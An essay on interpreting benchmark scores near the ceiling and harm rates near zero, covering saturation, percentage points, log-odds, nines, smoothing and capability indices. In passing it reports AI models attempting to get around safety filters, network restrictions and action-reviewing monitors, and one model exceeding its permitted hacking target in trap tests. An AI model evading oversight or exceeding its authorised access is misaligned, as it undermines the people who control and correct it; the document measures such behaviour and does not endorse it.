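# Reading and reporting gains when benchmark scores near the maximum or failure rates near zero

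## What happens to a measurement as it nears its limit?

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The tasks might be a few hundred physics questions with known solutions, or a few hundred faults in real software for the system to repair. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes benchmarks as standardized tests. As in a school exam, every candidate answers the same questions, so we can compare their marks, and no candidate can score above full marks. If a whole class scores 97 or 98 out of 100, the marks alone don't establish whether the pupils have all mastered the subject or the exam was too easy to show who knows more.

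AI systems now score near the maximum on many well-known tests. Safety tests run into the opposite limit, because developers count how often a system does something harmful, and for some behaviours that count is already at or near zero. Each new version then moves the published figure by a point or a tenth of a point, and a reader has to work out whether the change is meaningful.

### Scores, failure rates and harm rates

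In the simplest case a grader gives each item a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one, and the score is the average over the items. With n items and marks x₁ to xₙ:

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Some graders give partial credit, so an item can add 0.5, but the average still falls between 0 and 1. The failure rate is the share of trials that go wrong, or one minus the success rate, so a system that scores 99% on right-or-wrong items fails on 1% of them. The same improvement sounds small when reported as a rise in the success rate from 98% to 99%, but large when reported as a halving of the failure rate from 2% to 1%.

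A harm rate is a failure rate that counts harmful outputs or actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports that when the model received harmful requests in seven languages and 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, 96.34% of its responses did not help with the harm. The harm rate on these prompts was therefore 3.66%. Anthropic also measured how often the model refused requests that touched on sensitive subjects but deserved an answer, and published that result as a failure rate, 0.09%.

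So the same few pages give one result as a success rate near 100% and the next as a failure rate near zero, and the choice affects how the results look. The older Claude Opus 4.8 had a harmless response rate of 97.46%. Anthropic describes the newer model as slightly below its recent predecessors, which is fair for a drop of 1.12 points. Counted as failures, the same drop is an increase from about 25 to about 37 harmful responses per thousand prompts.

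A harm rate also depends heavily on what the trials are. The 3.66% rate applies to requests that Anthropic chose because they were harmful and gave to the model without its production safeguards. With the standing instructions used on the company's consumer site, the rate fell to 1.46%. When Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, it found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. These numbers do not conflict, because they have different denominators and count different things.

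### How differences disappear

The limit of a measurement is the end of its range, which is 100% for a score and zero for a failure rate. The failure rate is 100% minus the score, so the two limits are the same point, and the same arithmetic applies to capability and to harm.

Close to that point, real differences between systems shrink on the page. This is the ceiling effect, and a small invented test shows where it comes from. Suppose the test has 100 items, of which 97 are routine and three are hard. Systems A and B both get every routine item right. On hard items of this kind, A succeeds one time in twenty and B thirteen times in twenty, which anyone who gave the two systems hard work would soon notice. Yet A can expect a score of 97 + 3 × 0.05 = 97.15, and B a score of 97 + 3 × 0.65 = 98.95. Now change the mix of items and leave the systems alone:

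| Share of hard items | Expected score of A | Expected score of B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97.15% | 98.95% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 82.5% | 30 |
| 100% | 5% | 65% | 60 |

If h is the share of hard items, and a and b are the two systems' success rates on them, the gap between their overall scores is h × (b − a). With three hard items in a hundred, the gap is 3% of what it would be on a test made only of hard items. This compression comes from the choice of items, so a longer test with the same mix would measure the 1.8-point gap more precisely but would not widen it.

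Real tests are messier, since a harder test usually requires somewhat different skills, but the pattern is still easy to find. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at exactly the same score, 97.5%. On ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series where the system must work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, the same table lists Opus 5 at 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. Nobody could have predicted that gap from the tie at 97.5%, which was clearly poor evidence that the two models were equally capable. However, playing an unfamiliar game is a different task from solving a puzzle, so we can't conclude that the same gap existed on the first test and was obscured by the high scores.

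*SimGuide* (2026) shows the effect within a single benchmark. It compares several ways of giving a planning agent a record of its user's preferences, and repeats five comparisons with three underlying models. The benchmark separated the methods in all five comparisons with Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, but in only three with GPT-4o and two with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Better models completed more tasks perfectly regardless of the method, which left fewer tasks where a better method could raise the score.

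Harm rates compress in the same way. Blunt requests that any recent model will refuse correspond to the routine items, and patient, indirect requests correspond to the hard ones. Two models with very different resistance to persuasion can therefore both show a harm rate near zero. Anthropic's child-safety results show a roughly similar pattern. Claude Opus 5 and three of the four other models compared responded harmlessly to single harmful requests 100% of the time, and Anthropic calls this test saturated. Anthropic also ran longer conversations in which a simulated user tries to steer the model step by step. Without the consumer site's instructions, Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout in 86% of these conversations, plus or minus four points. The two tests use different marking schemes, so their figures can't be compared directly, but a model with a perfect score on the first still failed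 in about one conversation in seven on the second.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its attainable maximum and their scores no longer distinguish them. The attainable maximum is the score a faultless system would get, which may be a little under 100% if the answer key contains mistakes.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of 60 benchmarks, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the ceiling, for which they use the best score so far as a proxy. If the top models cluster at 40%, they call the benchmark stagnated instead. A better method may separate those models, but at 99% it would have little room to raise the score. They also decline to define saturation as reaching human level. A model can pass that level with much of the scale still above it.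 On a test of answering questions about images, Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) put the best model at 84.3% and people at about 80%, which left nearly 16 points above the model's score.

Saturation on a valid test can mean that the task is solved, as Akhtar and colleagues remark, but a saturated test cannot show how a system compares with its peers. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, discuss Sarvam-105B, an Indian model that scores 98.6% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems on which leading developers no longer report scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder collection of expert questions, the same model scores 11.2% with tools, and Claude Opus 5 scores 64.7%. The MATH-500 score is good evidence that Sarvam-105B is competent at that kind of mathematics, but a better model could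 score at most 1.4 points higher on the test.

Neural networks became prominent in 2012 through their results on ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million images for programs to classify. According to Stanford HAI, the best system classified 91% of the images correctly by 2021, and the record rose by 0.1 percentage points in 2022. Vanessa Parli, who helped steer the institute's annual survey of AI, concluded that "there just isn't really any improvement to be made". With 9% of images still misclassified, that gain removed about one error in ninety, whereas the same gain from 99.8% would have removed half of the errors.

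Several prominent results from 2026 are already at or near their limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that launched the model of that name in September, reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Two harm rates in the same tables reached zero. One is how often a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task, in a test designed as a trap, goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The other is the rate of attempts to get around the program that reviews the model's actions, which fell from 0.29% to 0.00%. Neither test can now record further improvement.

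*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on an index that combines many tests. A gain that large was possible because even strong models score only about 60 on the index. On ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9%, its successor could have gained at most a tenth of a percentage point, however much better it was.

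### Three changes of about one point

The difficulty comes down to three changes in a success rate, all of them about one point.

| Change in success rate | Gain in points | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 1.0 | 500 to 490 | 2% |
| 98% to 99% | 1.0 | 20 to 10 | 50% |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.9 | 10 to 1 | 90% |

The step from 99% to 99.9% is the smallest of the three in points, but it removes 90% of failures, while the step from 50% to 51% removes only 2%. Both columns are correct, but they matter for different purposes. Someone who pays a fixed price for every failure saves about the same in each row, because each step prevents nine or ten failures per thousand tasks. Someone who wants to run the system until it fails gains almost nothing from the step from 50% to 51%, but the step from 99% to 99.9% raises the average wait for a failure from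 100 tasks to 1,000.

Arguments about gains like these often go wrong because people give one answer to four separate questions. The size of the gain depends on the unit, and the table already shows two conflicting answers.

The size of a gain is a poor guide to how much labour, money and computing power it took. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which makes the test, reports that the model scored 62.7% under the test's standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% under a setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The 37-point difference required no new model, and the higher-scoring run cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

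Whether a gain near the maximum is real depends on the test as much as on the system. SWE-bench Verified, on which Anthropic reports 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, has 500 software problems. On a test of that length, going from 98% to 99% means solving five more problems. Luck, a few grading errors or some prior exposure to the answers could account for that. A count of zero failures raises the same doubt. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the document's account of its limitations to say that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

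The value of a gain depends on how much harm a failure does and how closely the test resembles the work. Halving the errors of a program that suggests films is a modest benefit, but for a program that changes hospital records unsupervised, it may determine whether anyone should use the program at all, provided that the errors in the test are the kind that would happen in the hospital. ARC Prize regards GPT-6 Astra's result on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark as a major milestone but not as proof of general intelligence, partly because the benchmark's games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and much real work has neither.

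## In what units can a gain near the limit be stated?

A system has success rate s and failure rate f. An improvement raises s from s₁ to s₂ and lowers f from f₁ to f₂. People state the size of that improvement in percentage points, relative error reduction, log-odds or nines.

On a single test, the choice of unit can't change which of two systems is ahead, because a higher score also means a lower failure rate, higher log-odds and more nines. The choice matters when someone compares gains that begin at different scores or averages results from several tests.

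### Percentage points and relative error reduction

A percentage-point gain is the plain difference between two scores:

gain in points = 100 × (s₂ − s₁)

A gain of one percentage point always means one more success per hundred trials. Leaderboards and launch pages use points because they need no explanation and convert directly into counts of tasks. But scores can't exceed 100%, so a score near the limit can rise by only a few points.

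Forecasters sometimes overlook that a percentage score cannot exceed 100%. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a 2026 Substack post, criticises the exponential curves that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, drew through several sets of benchmark scores. One of them followed GDPval, which compares AI with human experts. The curve stood at 87% on March 5 and doubled every 237 days, so it would pass 100% around April 21. The post recommends an S-shaped logistic curve instead, which flattens as it approaches the ceiling.

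Relative error reduction is the share of the earlier failures that the improvement removed:

relative error reduction = (f₁ − f₂) / f₁

When a score rises from 98% to 99%, the error rate falls from 2% to 1%, so the share of errors removed is (2 − 1) / 2, or 50%. Medical researchers call this relative risk reduction. It is useful to a developer who wants to know how much of a known problem an update fixed, and it can't exceed 100%.

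A relative reduction also hides the starting point. Halving a failure rate of 20% prevents 1,000 failures per 10,000 trials, while halving a rate of 0.02% prevents only one, yet both are 50% reductions. Any fall to zero is a 100% reduction, so GPT-6 Astra's falls to zero from 48.2% and from 0.29% look identical.

The size of a relative change also depends on its direction. Anthropic's multilingual harm rate rose from 2.54% to 3.66%, a 44% increase, but a later model that returned the rate to 2.54% would reduce it by only 31%.

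### Odds and log-odds

The odds of success are the number of successes per failure, s / f. A system that succeeds 98% of the time has odds of 49 to 1, and at 99% the odds are 99 to 1, slightly more than double. Log-odds, which statisticians also call the logit, are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(s / f)

A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 98% has 3.89 and 99% has 4.60. The log-odds scale has no upper or lower limit. It is also symmetric, so a harm rate of 2% has log-odds of −3.89, and counting harms instead of harmless answers reverses the sign of a change but keeps its size.

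The gain splits into two parts:

gain in log-odds = ln(s₂ / s₁) + ln(f₁ / f₂)

The first part of a log-odds gain measures how much the successes grew, and the second measures how much the failures shrank. When a score rises from 98% to 99%, the first part is 0.01 and the second is 0.69. A log-odds gain is therefore almost entirely due to the fall in failures near the ceiling and to the rise in successes near the floor.

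Log-odds are mostly a tool for people who build models of scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method for predicting a new AI model's missing benchmark scores from the few it already has. Log-odds are one of several scales the method can use. Predictions made in log-odds always convert back to a percentage between 0 and 100, while a straight line drawn in points can leave that range. The logistic curve favored in the Substack post is a straight line in log-odds.

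*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a chat model acts on needs that the user has implied but not stated. In its hardest part, where the model should offer something useful after the user has said the task is finished, the weakest model passed 1% of the time and the best 37%. Raw pass rates made it look as if small models lack this ability and large ones suddenly acquire it, so the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, which spread out the low scores. They compared 16 models across 24 styles of user and found that an awkward style lowered most models' log-odds by broadly similar amounts. This pattern is hard to see in the raw rates because half of them are close to zero.

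### Nines

Nines count the nines at the front of a success rate, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. The formula fills in the values between:

nines = −log₁₀(f)  gain in nines = log₁₀(f₁ / f₂)

A success rate of 98% is 1.7 nines. The scale starts at zero, for a system that always fails, and has no upper end.

Engineers have long used nines to state the availability of computer services and the purity of materials. AI developers now use them for agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) discusses the "march of nines", AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's phrase for raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task 36.6% of the time. With one more nine per step (99.9%), it finishes about 90% of the time.

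In 2021 the mathematician Terence Tao proposed "nines of safety" as a general unit for the chance of avoiding a bad outcome such as death, accident or illness. He objected that how good a percentage is depends heavily on the setting. For example, 60% of the vote is a landslide, but few patients would choose an operation with a 60% chance of success. Tao remarked that success rates of 98% and 99% look similar but differ by 0.3 nines, while 50% and 51% differ by only about 0.01 nines.

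He also argued that nines replace multiplication with addition. A precaution that stops 90% of the remaining failures adds one nine, whatever the starting level. Seat belts roughly halve deaths in car accidents, so they add about 0.3 nines. Repetition subtracts nines. The chance of getting through m trials without a failure has about log₁₀(m) fewer nines than the chance for a single trial. An activity with six nines of safety has about three if someone does it a thousand times.

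Tao stressed that this subtraction assumes independent trials. Suppose nine workers in ten always do a job perfectly and the tenth always gets it wrong. A worker picked at random has one nine of safety on the first attempt and still has one nine after ten, because the same people fail every time. AI systems can behave like this too, if they fail only on certain kinds of request and do so every time. Tao also advised against quoting more than one decimal place, since people rarely know a risk precisely enough to justify it.

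Near 100%, the number of nines and the base-10 log-odds are almost equal. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) states safety thresholds in base-10 log-odds, where 99.99% is almost exactly 4, the same as its number of nines. With natural logarithms, each extra nine in this range adds about 2.30 to the log-odds. The two measures differ more at lower rates, and at 50% the log-odds are 0 while the number of nines is about 0.3.

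### Do readers understand logarithmic units?

Some readers of Tao's proposal replied that a unit meant to help people who struggle with numbers should not need a long explanation. One doubted that most people know how much stronger a magnitude 6 earthquake is than a magnitude 5, and suggested that "ten times safer" works as well as "an extra nine".

Experiments with graphs give this objection some support. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of the country's COVID-19 deaths. Half saw an ordinary scale and half saw a logarithmic one. They were then asked in which of two periods deaths had risen more. The published log-odds coefficients imply that 84% of those who saw the ordinary scale answered correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one.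 On a similar question about an invented disease, which nobody could answer from the news, the figures were 92% and 10%. Guessing between two periods would give about 50%, so the logarithmic graph must have misled people. They presumably took a flatter curve to mean a smaller rise in deaths.

Other results are more favorable to logarithmic scales. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that a logarithmic scale helped people anticipate where an epidemic was heading, at a growth rate of about 31%. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* found that the scale had no effect on support for confinement, although supporting a policy is different from understanding a graph.

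The two findings about comprehension are compatible, since a logarithmic scale seems to help with questions about ratios and hurt with questions about amounts. Someone who hears that a system has gained 0.3 nines may readily see that failures halved but struggle to say how many failures that prevented. This example is an extrapolation, because all three studies tested graphs of an epidemic, not single figures such as "2.3 nines".

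### The same gains in four units

| Change in success rate | Points | Relative error reduction | Log-odds | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 2% | 0.04 | 0.009 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 50% to 90% | 40 | 80% | 2.20 | 0.70 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.9 | 90% | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 11% | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.30 |

In points, the rise from 50% to 90% is much larger than the rise from 99% to 99.9%. The second gain is larger in the other three units, though only slightly in log-odds. That agreement does not by itself show that the other three are better measures than points.

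Log-odds and relative error reduction can rank the same two gains differently, as the last two rows show. The rise from 10% to 20% is larger than the rise from 90% to 95% in log-odds (0.81 against 0.75) but much smaller in relative error reduction (11% against 50%). The first rise doubles the successes and the second halves the failures. Either change adds 0.69 to the log-odds, and the small remainder comes from the accompanying fall in failures or rise in successes. Relative error reduction depends only on failures, and the first rise cuts those by just 10 points, from 90% to 80%.

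Gains in nines and relative error reductions always rank improvements in the same order, because a relative error reduction of r is a gain of −log₁₀(1 − r) nines. The remaining choice is whether to count successes or failures. If a program proposes drug candidates and laboratory tests weed out the bad ones, raising its success rate from 10% to 20% doubles its useful output. If a program controls a vehicle, its owner will care about failures. We can't tell from the formulas whether equal steps in any of these units mean equal progress in ability.

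The choice of unit also affects averages, and can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose system A scores 50% on one test and 99.9% on another, and system B scores 60% and 99%. B has the higher average score, 79.5% to 74.95%, but A has the higher average log-odds, 3.45 to 2.50, because A's 0.9-point lead near 100% is a larger difference in log-odds than B's ten-point lead near 50%.

### Scores of exactly 0% or 100%

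At a score of 100%, the failure rate is zero, so odds and nines are both undefined. Odds would require dividing by zero, and nines would require taking the logarithm of zero. At a score of 0%, log-odds are again undefined, but nines equal zero. Relative error reduction can be calculated when a system reaches zero failures, but not when it starts with zero failures.

This problem is common in current results. GPT-6 Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench has no finite log-odds. A failure rate printed as 0.00% may be a true zero or any rate below 0.005%, so it could mean anything from 4.3 nines upwards.

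The usual repair adds half a success and half a failure to the count before taking the logarithm. With k successes in n trials:

smoothed log-odds = ln[(k + 0.5) / (n − k + 0.5)]

Harfi and colleagues use this formula because several small models failed every trial in some categories. Adding a half also reduces the bias in log-odds calculated from a limited number of trials. *Estimation of heterogeneity variance based on a generalized Q statistic in meta‐analysis* notes that adding 0.5 to the events and 1 to the trials cancels the largest part of that bias. But *Inference for binomial probability based on dependent Bernoulli random variables* shows that the cancellation works only for independent trials. If a benchmark contains many variants of the same question, so that a system tends to pass or fail them together, some of the bias remains however long the test is.

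Smoothing has an awkward consequence for perfect scores. When k = n, the formula reduces to ln(2n + 1), which depends on nothing except the length of the test:

| Result | Smoothed success rate | Log-odds | Nines | Gain over 98% on the same test, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 out of 50 | 99.02% | 4.62 | 2.01 | 1.12 |
| 500 out of 500 | 99.90% | 6.91 | 3.00 | 3.06 |
| 5,000 out of 5,000 | 99.99% | 9.21 | 4.00 | 5.32 |

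Each tenfold increase in the number of trials adds about one nine to the same perfect score. This is partly reasonable, because 5,000 successes in a row are better evidence of reliability than 50. But a reader who sees only the figures 4.62 and 6.91 could easily mistake a difference between two tests for a difference between two systems. A rise from 98% to 100% is two points on any test, but in smoothed log-odds it is nearly five times as large on the longest test here as on the shortest.

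Other repairs also depend on arbitrary constants. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that each draw on several mental skills, squeezes every score into the range from 0.001 to 0.999 before taking log-odds. A perfect score then becomes 6.9, regardless of the number of trials. With a range from 0.0001 to 0.9999, it would become 9.2. Changing the range left the GIM leaderboard essentially unchanged, but typical scores there lie well inside the limits. The choice of range would affect results much more on a saturated test, where many scores are perfect.

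An odds ratio, which is one set of odds divided by another, can be infinite when a count is zero, and the number substituted for it can dominate an average. *MorphoHELM* (2026), a benchmark for software that analyses microscope images of cells, uses odds ratios. Earlier researchers had replaced infinite ones with a very large number, and on one task the average was 32.1 even though 83% of the individual values were zero. MorphoHELM instead adds 0.5 to each count, but only when one of the counts is zero, because in small samples adding it in every case would shift results that needed no correction. Statisticians don't all agree on the amount to add. *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test* describes 0.5 as common practice but also recounts a dispute over a proposal to add 1 to two of the counts.

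### One result on three scales

Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, recalculated their main result in several units, which few papers do. They studied a benchmark in which a search model must find a reworded version of a given mathematics problem. A language model wrote the reworded versions, and the authors suspected that a search model could score well by learning the language model's style.

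One copy of a search model learned from examples written with the benchmark's own instructions, and a second copy learned from examples that an algebra program had checked. On the benchmark's easy tier, the first copy scored 62.38% and the second 17.05%, a lead of 45.33 points. On real duplicates, which were olympiad problems that different countries had printed in different languages, the scores were 66.26% and 56.52%, a lead of 9.74 points. The other 35.59 points, or 78.5% of the original lead, did not carry over to real data.

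One of these leads starts at 17% and the other at 57%, so comparing them in percentage points might have exaggerated the contrast. In log-odds the leads are 2.09 and 0.41, and 80.3% of the first fails to carry over. In relative error reduction they are 55% and 22%, and the share that fails to carry over is 60.0%. In nines, which the paper did not use, it would be about 68%.

Habibullah and colleagues found a larger lead on the benchmark than on real data on all three of their scales and in each of eight repeated training runs, so the choice of unit did not create the difference. The claim that about four fifths of the lead disappears is weaker, since on one reasonable scale the share is three fifths. They keep the point figure in their main text and give the range in an appendix.

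Their conclusion held partly because one lead was much larger than the other and none of the four scores was close to a limit. If a training method raised scores from 10% to 20% on one test and from 90% to 95% on another, the first gain would be larger in percentage points and log-odds, but the second would be larger in relative error reduction and nines.

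## Is there a scale on which equal gains mean equal progress?

We can use percentage points, log-odds or nines to compare gains that start at different scores, such as a step from 98% to 99% and one from 50% to 51%. But we would need a separate reason to think that any of these scales measures progress in ability or safety.

### Order and distance

An ordinal scale records only order. Finishing places in a race, for example, don't show how far apart the runners were. An interval scale also records distance, so equal differences on it stand for equal amounts of the thing measured. The usual example is temperature in degrees Celsius. A rise from 20°C to 30°C is half as large as a rise from 100°C to 120°C, and the ratio is the same in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 36 degrees. Squaring every Celsius reading would keep these temperatures in the right order, but the first rise would shrink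 to about a ninth of the second.

As a count of completed tasks, a benchmark score is an interval scale, because every point is worth the same number of tasks. Problems arise when people read the score as a measure of ability. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August, separates two inferences: from the score to whatever the test measured, and from that to what people care about. Both inferences can be somewhat inexact and still show which model is better, since a model that does better on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics. To show how much better it is, both must be almost exact.

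### When a difference between two gains disappears

The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus argued in *On interpretation of interactions* (1978) that response probabilities are interesting only for what we can learn from them about some underlying quantity, so a researcher has to specify how the two are related. He was writing about interactions, where a treatment seems to help one group more than another.

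Suppose a training method raises a weak model's score from 60% to 80% and a strong model's from 90% to 96%.

| Unit | Weak model's gain | Strong model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 6 |
| Log-odds | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Nines | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The method helps the weak model more in points, both models equally in log-odds, and the strong model more in nines. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) note in *Buy three but get only two* that an interaction like this may be just two additive effects measured on a nonlinear scale.

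A line of algebra shows when the ambiguity goes away. Let the weak model go from a₁ to a₂ and the strong one from b₁ to b₂, and let g be any transformation that keeps scores in order. Then

[g(a₂) − g(a₁)] − [g(b₂) − g(b₁)] = [g(b₁) − g(a₁)] − [g(b₂) − g(a₂)]

The left side is the difference between the two gains. The right side is the strong model's lead before training minus its lead afterwards. If the strong model is ahead both times, both leads are positive, and the choice of g determines which is larger. But if the weak model overtakes, so that the two lines cross on a graph, the second lead is negative and the right side is positive for every g. A model that goes from 60% to 96% has gained more than one that goes from 80% to 90% under every g, because the first range contains the second.

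The ranges from 50% to 51% and from 98% to 99% do not overlap, so we can't tell from the order of the scores which gain is larger.

Some transformations are much less plausible than others, though. Habibullah and colleagues compared a lead from 17.05% to 62.38% with a lead from 56.52% to 66.26%, and found the first larger in every unit they tried. Neither range contains the other, so it is mathematically possible for some scale to reverse the result. To do so while applying to both tests, the scale would have to count the four points between 62.38% and 66.26% as more than the 39 points between 17.05% and 56.52%. I know of no reason to expect that.

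### The case for a common scale

Educational testers met this problem early, because pupils who sit exams of different difficulty still need comparable marks. They solved it with item response models, which infer each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a right answer equal ability minus difficulty. A candidate whose ability is 1 higher than another's therefore has log-odds 1 higher on every question, easy or hard.

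This is the best argument for treating log-odds as an interval scale, and it depends on an empirical claim that could be false. Chess ratings use essentially the same formula, with an opponent in place of the question. A lead of 100 rating points means about a 64% chance of winning, however good the two players are. According to Lewis, chess ratings once assumed a bell curve and switched to the logistic curve because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the bell curve predicted. So the results of enough games can provide evidence for one curve over another.

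Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a similar model for AI systems. Their work, a collaboration between the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. It treats a whole benchmark as a single item:

score = logistic(a × (C − D)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. When a model's capability increases from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

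The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have held 6,802, so about four fifths of the scores were missing, and the model has to rely on overlaps. An invented example shows how that works. Take an easy test and a hard test, both with a slope of 1. Model X takes both and scores 88% and 27%, which are log-odds of 2 and −1, so the hard test must be 3 units more difficult. Model W takes only the easy test and scores 50%. Models Y and Z take only the hard test and score 73% and 88%. With the easy test's difficulty set at zero, the formula fills in the rest:

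| Model | Capability | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 50% | 5% (predicted) |
| X | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Y | 4 | 98.2% (predicted) | 73% |
| Z | 5 | 99.3% (predicted) | 88% |

W and Y never took the same test, but they can be compared through X, which took both. Y and Z are 15 points apart on the hard test but would be only 1.1 points apart on the easy one, where luck could easily hide the difference. The index can therefore still separate models that score near the top of one benchmark, because harder benchmarks supply most of the information about them. If two models had taken both tests, their scores would also determine the tests' relative slopes. For example, if the log-odds gap between the models were 2 on one test and 1 on the other, the first test's slope would be twice the second's.

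How well two tests can be connected depends on how much they overlap. If every model scored near 100% on the old test and near zero on the new one, nobody could say how far apart in difficulty the tests were. Ho and colleagues suspect a related problem, that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had yet done well on them. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

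As with Celsius, the zero and the size of the unit are conventions. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. With the slopes above, a rise from 98% to 99% on ARC-AGI corresponds to about 3.3 index points, and a rise from 50% to 51% to about 0.2. On WeirdML, the same rises correspond to about 9 and 0.5 points. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the scale linear and says that a 10-point jump should "in theory" be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in index points.

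Two checks support treating the index as more than a summary of the scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the model's predictions had an average R² of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Ho and colleagues then refitted the model 100 times, each time leaving out a random share of the benchmarks. The median estimate of progress among leading models was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis.

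In principle, the same formula could put harm rates on a scale, with attack strength in place of benchmark difficulty, but all 38 benchmarks in the study measured capability.

### How much the assumed curve contributes

*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (Choi, 2026) explains why test results alone cannot determine the intervals on an ability scale. If we apply any increasing transformation to ability and redraw every item's curve to match, the model predicts exactly the same answers. Ho and colleagues needed to fix only the scale's zero and unit because they had already assumed that every benchmark follows a logistic curve.

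Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped line, on which the score rises in proportion to capability but cannot go below 0% or above 100%. It fitted about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve, though the logistic did slightly better on two other measures of fit. The choice of curve therefore seems to matter little for tracking broad trends, but it matters a great deal for gains near the limit. The table gives the progress that each curve implies, as a multiple of the progress from 50% to 51%. It includes the bell-curve formula that chess abandoned, which Ho and colleagues did not fit.

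| Assumed curve | 98% to 99% | 99% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped line | 1 | 0.9 |
| Bell curve (cumulative normal) | 11 | 30 |
| Logistic | 18 | 58 |

Depending on the curve, the step from 98% to 99% is either the same size as the step from 50% to 51% or 18 times as large, and the scores behind the index fit both curves about equally well. Lewis points out that scores near the limits are too noisy to distinguish the curves, so almost any curve that is roughly straight in the middle fits adequately.

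More data might settle the question, as it did in chess, but only if the curve relating scores to general capability has the same shape for every benchmark. Lewis doubts that it does, because he sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all relate to general capability in the same way. If each benchmark may have its own curve, the results determine only the order of the models.

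Lewis expects that a different curve would change the gaps between neighbouring models but leave the long upward trend much the same. He reports a correlation of about 0.97 between models' index values and their plain ranks. Epoch AI's claim that the index is "in theory" linear is compatible with much of this criticism if it means linear given the logistic model. The claim is harder to defend if it means that equal gains on the index are equally impressive.

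The model in the index paper estimated that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may be twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but many users had found the earlier jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that a steady stream of releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later jump less noticeable, or that sparse data had distorted the estimates for older models. Lewis's explanation is that the intervals came from the modelling assumptions and did not have to match anyone's impressions. Deciding between these explanations seems hard without an independent measure of capability.

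### Tests designed around current models

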